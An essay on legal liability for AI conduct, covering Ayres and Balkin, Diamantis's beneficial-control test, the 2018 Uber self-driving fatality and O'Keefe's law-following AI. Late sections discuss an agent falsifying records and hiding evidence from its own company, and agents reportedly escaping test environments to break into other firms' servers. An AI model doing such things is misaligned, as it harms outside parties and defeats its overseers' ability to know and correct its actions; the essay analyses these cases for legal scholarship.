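Diamantis keeps the mental states that the law requires but changes where courts may find them. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin instead propose changing the requirement. They regard AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. Where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human being, they would ask whether the people and companies that designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

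They argue that the law sets demanding mental-state requirements mainly to protect human freedom. If newspapers could lose a lawsuit over any careless mistake about a politician, they would hold back true stories as well as false ones. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be scared into silence. This argument is less convincing when the defendant is a company, because the people who run it respond to legal risk. A bank worried about negligence suits might withdraw a lending model that was fairer than its loan officers.

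In the trading case, a court following Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the bank had taken reasonable care over what its program could read. It wouldn't have to decide what the bank knew or whether it meant to deceive anyone. Ayres and Balkin point to a similar idea in a Senate bill of December 2023, which Congress did not pass. The bill would have removed the mental-state requirement for securities violations involving AI, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Ayres and Balkin's approach makes it easier to hold a careless bank liable, but a careful bank could escape liability even though its program had traded on the takeover plans. Under respondeat superior, good supervision doesn't automatically excuse a bank whose human trader broke the law. The approach could therefore treat a bank more leniently for using a program, which is odd given that Ayres and Balkin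 also say nobody should "obtain a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent" for a human one.

The problem is greater for offences that require purpose. A lender that failed to test its model was careless, and a court can order it to compensate the applicants, but a court that found purposeful discrimination would be accusing it of a different wrong. Ayres and Balkin's second method is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. But the 20-point gap in the lending example was foreseeable, so the lender would be presumed to have intended it even if the address rule had a good business reason. The law would then no longer distinguish between acting because of an effect and acting in spite of it, but only for lenders that use software.

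Neither method helps with pricing. A retailer might foresee high prices, or even want them, without agreeing on them with anyone. To hold the retailer liable for unreasonable pricing, a court would have to invent a duty that human competitors don't owe.

### Looking for intent in the system's design

Mukherjee and Chang keep the traditional categories of fault but propose new evidence for them. Evidence of intent would come from the system's goals, such as the reward that developers used in training. Evidence of foresight would come from its ability to predict outcomes, such as warnings in its logs, and evidence of care from its safeguards, such as filters on its output. A court would then use a diagram of the links between people, companies and AI systems to help divide responsibility among them. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the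 system to the human choices behind it. Diamantis would instead attribute the system's states directly to the company.

With this approach, lawyers know which documents to ask for, and more than one company can be held responsible. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to SafeRent, a company that scored prospective tenants. Applicants alleged that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters by giving too much weight to credit history and too little to government housing vouchers. The parties settled in 2024, and SafeRent accepted five years of restrictions on scoring voucher holders. Mukherjee and Chang would hold the vendor responsible for the design and the landlord responsible for choosing the tool. However, this was an unequal-effect claim, which they analyze using foresight and care, without needing the evidence of intent. The example therefore doesn't show how they would prove a purpose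 to discriminate.

Their own examples suggest that this would be difficult. They say that designing a system's reward to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe, but that a goal like maximising user engagement at all costs might point only to recklessness or negligence. By that standard, a lending model's goal of predicting repayment is not evidence of a purpose to discriminate. Nor does a trading program's goal of making money show an intent to break the law, since the program has the same goal when it trades lawfully. A system's goals are the best evidence of intent when somebody has written an unlawful goal into it, but in that case courts can usually already attribute the programmer's intent to the company under respondeat superior.

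The evidence of foresight is similarly limited in the trading case. Mukherjee and Chang use a system's predictions and logs to show what its developer should have known, but liability under Rule 10b5-1 depends on what the trader was aware of. In the pricing case, they treat the RealPage landlords' decision to hand over pricing to a shared system as the agreement. Two retailers that run separate programs, each to maximise its own profit, however, have made no such decision.

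Mukherjee and Chang accept that no one is at fault when a reasonable developer couldn't have foreseen the harm and the safeguards were sound. Under Diamantis's rule, jurors could still find purpose in such a case, which is the rule's main advantage for a prosecutor and the main reason to distrust it. The kind of evidence that Mukherjee and Chang recommend would make the rule safer to use, because jurors could check their reading of the pattern against what the company had built. They could see, for example, that the lender had rewarded the model that learned from the retired loan officers for matching those officers' decisions, not for predicting who would repay.

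## The fatal Uber crash of 2018 and the question of who acted

In the business cases, it is clear who acted. The bank bought the shares, whichever program placed the order, and the dispute is about what the bank knew. When a self-driving car kills someone, it is less clear that the company acted.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

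According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

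With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such situations, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second the car could no longer stop in time, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that could only reduce the force of a crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, if the car had braked as hard as the system allowed from the moment of the alarm, and the brakes had responded at once, it would have hit her at about half that speed.

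The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, since an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

### Was there an ordinary case against Uber?

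In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office had taken the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had once partnered with Uber, according to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain its decision about Uber.

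Diamantis gave a more specific explanation in 2021, telling Corporate Crime Reporter that the prosecutor had reportedly failed to find an individual employee with the mental state for manslaughter. That may have been Polk's reason, but she did not give it publicly. It is also hard to reconcile with the case against Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona requires recklessness. So at least one Uber employee did have a culpable mental state.

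Arizona law may be another reason, because the state does not apply respondeat superior in its broad federal form. For a felony such as manslaughter, a company is generally guilty only if its directors or a senior manager took part in the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. Vasquez was neither a director nor a manager, so a prosecutor would have needed evidence against someone more senior.

The NTSB found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests because the radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more test cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. In the ten months to February 2018, they caught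 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its software could not predict jaywalking.

The phone violations are the most damaging of these facts, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. Managers who kept learning that operators used their phones, and still left one operator alone with the car, arguably ignored a known danger. But they had banned phones and dismissed offenders, and they may have believed this was enough, which would make them only negligent. Arizona's negligent homicide law covers a gross failure to notice a serious risk, so criminal liability might still have been possible without a reckless manager.

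The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and it published these findings eight months after Polk's decision, so a prosecutor would have needed her own evidence about particular managers. But the crash is a better example of how a company can spread responsibility among many people, each of whom can blame someone else, than of harm for which every human was innocent.

The civil claim was resolved faster, with Uber settling with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Diamantis attributes the speed to public relations, though a strong negligence claim would explain it equally well.

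### What it means for a company to act

Diamantis suggests that Uber arguably committed a lesser offence, driving "in reckless disregard for the safety of persons". The 2020 article offers a way to establish that recklessness. A human driver might see something in the road ahead, be unable to tell whether it was a car or a bicycle, and drive on towards it at over 40 mph. If she then kept her foot off the brake for another second after realising that she was about to hit it, a jury could easily call that reckless, and under equal treatment it could say the same of Uber.

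But the offence also requires that Uber drove the car, and the 2020 article doesn't explain how Uber could have done so. Diamantis acknowledged a year later that he had "conspicuously avoided" the question of what it means for an algorithm to act.

A defendant's act connects him to the injury, and his mental state determines whether he deserves blame for it. In *The Body Corporate*, Diamantis points out that courts seldom notice the difference when the defendant is a company, because respondeat superior attributes both the act and the mental state of the same employee to the company.

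In law, an act is just a bodily movement, whatever the person was thinking. A court could therefore treat the car's movement as Uber's act without supposing that the software had a mind. Similarly, when a woman knocks over a vase with her hand, we attribute the act to her without treating her hand as a separate person.

### Why control and benefit must go together

Respondeat superior has two justifications. Employers control their employees, and they profit from their employees' work, so it is fair to hold them liable for the harm it causes. Diamantis argues that both justifications apply equally to software.

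If control were enough, an algorithm's conduct would be the company's act whenever the company had substantial power to prevent the harm. A court would consider whether the company could design the algorithm, modify it, override it or shut it down. The company wouldn't need all of these powers, and it might hold some indirectly, through its influence over a supplier. Diamantis thinks this test is too broad. A social media company has all these powers over its platform, so it would count as having sent every abusive message and copied every pirated film its users posted. He sees nothing to gain from blaming the company for what users do, as long as it supervises the platform responsibly.

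If benefit were enough, a company would act through any algorithm that substantially benefited it. Diamantis's counterexample is internet search. He cites estimates that Google makes between about $10 and $359 from each user, while the average user values search services at $17,500. A furniture shop that relies on Google every day may benefit greatly, but it would be absurd to say that the shop had acted when Google misused somebody's personal data. Diamantis adds that Google's owner, Alphabet, would escape. This doesn't follow, because Alphabet also earns large sums from search. A test based on benefit alone would cover Alphabet, but it would wrongly cover the shop too.

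Under Diamantis's beneficial-control account, an algorithm's conduct is the company's act only if the company both controls the algorithm and benefits from it. The furniture shop is not liable because it doesn't control Google. The social media company is not liable if it doesn't profit from the illegal posts, but that is hard to argue when a platform sells advertising beside everything its users post.

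### Uber's car and a rented model

Uber easily meets the test because it designed, monitored and modified the driving system, could override it or stop the road tests, and ran the cars for its own commercial benefit. So on this account, Uber drove the car that killed Herzberg. A prosecutor would still have to prove that Uber had the required mental state, either by inferring it from patterns of conduct, as Diamantis proposes, or in some other way.

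Uber gained nothing from hitting Herzberg, however, so the relevant benefit must come from running the software. In the social media example, Diamantis looks instead at whether the company profits from the illegal use itself. He could reconcile the two cases by saying that a user had used the platform for his own ends, whereas nobody had taken over Uber's car.

The test is harder to apply when companies share a system. Suppose a debt collector rents a language model from a developer to write to debtors. The collector writes the model's instructions, reads samples of its messages and can stop any message before it goes out. The model starts generating false threats of arrest, which federal law forbids. The collector controls the model and benefits from it by keeping a share of whatever debtors pay, so the threats are the collector's acts. The developer also has control, because it trained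 the model and can modify it or cut off access. It collects a monthly fee, and if a court considers that fee a substantial benefit, the threats are the developer's acts too.

Suppose the developer runs the whole service and the collector only receives the money. The collector's only control is that it can cancel its subscription. That can hardly be enough, since the furniture shop can also stop using Google. A large collector might still have indirect control because the developer depends on its business, but a small one would not. Small firms would then have a reason to rent a finished service and ask few questions about it, much as companies have used independent contractors. The debtors could still sue the developer, but that helps them only if the developer has money.

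Diamantis admits that the test would be expensive to use. Both sides would need evidence, often from several companies, about who had what control over an algorithm and who made money from it. Nobody could say in advance how much control or benefit is "substantial", so companies would be unsure whether they would be liable. He considers fixed thresholds, such as a dollar amount for the benefit, but expects that companies would divide up their powers and profits to stay below them. Strict liability wouldn't avoid the problem, because a court would still have to decide whose algorithm it was.

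Diamantis also anticipates the complaint that the test is too broad, since he and most other scholars make the same complaint about respondeat superior. He answers that the test only determines whether the company acted. A company with no culpable mental state would still escape liability for most offences. The test's practical reach therefore depends on the rule for mental states that courts pair with it.

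### From a company's acts to its employees

Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, turned the test into a rule about employment. If a company has substantial control over an algorithm and benefits substantially from it, the company employs the algorithm and is liable for the harm it causes, as it would be for a human employee. Courts may find this easier to adopt because they already have many rules about employees.

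It also gives up an advantage of the 2021 version, in which Diamantis separated acts from mental states so that courts could judge a company's fault by something better than respondeat superior. The rules about employees combine the two again, but an algorithm has no thoughts for a court to attribute to the company. The court might have to imagine what a human employee would have been thinking in the algorithm's place, which is close to the comparison Diamantis proposed in 2020.

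In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) sets out criteria for judging any model that makes one party liable for an algorithm's actions. They include good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption, and support for programming values such as explainability, which means people can understand why a system acted as it did. He writes in the abstract that most available models fail, but does not name them there.

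Diamantis's earlier models would be easy to adopt, because judges could apply them without waiting for a legislature. They might also produce better outcomes than a rule that ignores software, though no court has tried them. They are weaker on explainability. Under the beneficial-control test, a company gains nothing by understanding its system, because it can train a model and shut it down without being able to explain anything the model does. The 2020 method does somewhat better, because a lender that can explain its model's decisions is more likely to persuade a jury that it had no purpose to discriminate.

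### Should AI systems obey the law themselves?

All of these models put the pressure on companies. In *Law-Following AI 4* (2022), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argues that it would be better to directly require AI agents to follow the law. O'Keefe later developed the proposal with three co-authors in the *Fordham Law Review* (2025).

Suppose a haulage firm's AI agent can save the firm $10,000 by falsifying a safety record. The fine is $50,000 and the chance of discovery is 10%, so the expected fine is $5,000. An agent that aims only to protect the firm's finances will falsify the record. If it can also hide the evidence and cut the chance of discovery to 1%, the expected fine falls to $500. The firm's liability therefore gives the agent a reason to hide what it did. An agent built to obey the law would leave the record alone, because falsifying it is illegal whether or not anybody finds out.

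In a related argument that he considers decisive, O'Keefe says that an agent able to estimate its owner's liability must already be able to tell what is illegal, so its developer might as well make it act on that knowledge. He adds that a human employee can be punished herself even when her employer is also liable, whereas an AI agent faces no punishment.

Diamantis could reply that liability influences the people who design and supervise an agent, and doesn't depend on the agent's own calculations. A law-abiding agent costs money to build and may be less useful to some customers, so companies need a reason to build one, which liability gives them. Such an agent can also make mistakes. Uber's software could hardly have obeyed a law about pedestrians while it classified Herzberg as a vehicle. After a mistake like that, the victim's family still needs somebody to sue.

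O'Keefe accepts that further work on vicarious liability may be valuable, so the two approaches are compatible. His objection is most serious for an agent that can hide its conduct from its own company as well as from the authorities, because the company can't correct conduct it doesn't know about.

### AI agents that broke into other systems

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems, which prompted a European Commission inquiry. Such intrusions are a hard test for Diamantis's models because computer-crime laws usually require intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it.

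In a hypothetical case, an AI company's agent enters another firm's server during a security exercise and copies some files. No employee wanted this or knew about it, so under respondeat superior the company had no intent and did not commit the offence. A court that followed Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care to contain the agent.

Under the beneficial-control account, the AI company could argue that it lost control once the agent got out. Accepting that argument would reward the company for weak containment, so a court would do better to look at the powers it had when it designed the exercise and started the agent. The company could also argue that it gained nothing from breaking into the server, but Diamantis treats the collision as Uber's act even though Uber gained nothing from it. If the benefit of running the tests is enough, the break-in also counts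 as the AI company's act.

The 2020 proposal assesses mental state by comparison with an employee who did the same thing. She accessed the server intentionally if she knew it belonged to an outside firm that had not agreed to the exercise, but not if she thought it was part of the exercise. The agent's logs may help show which description fits better, although an agent's stated reasons aren't always a reliable guide to what produced its behaviour. Jurors could also consider what the company did next. A company that stopped the tests and warned the other firm would look very different from one that carried on after a third break-in.

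*Employed Algorithms* could lead to a harsher result. Under the rules for employees, a company can be liable even when the employee disobeyed its orders. If a court found that a human in the agent's place would have acted intentionally, the company could be guilty despite careful containment and a prompt warning. It would then have less reason to disclose the break-in.
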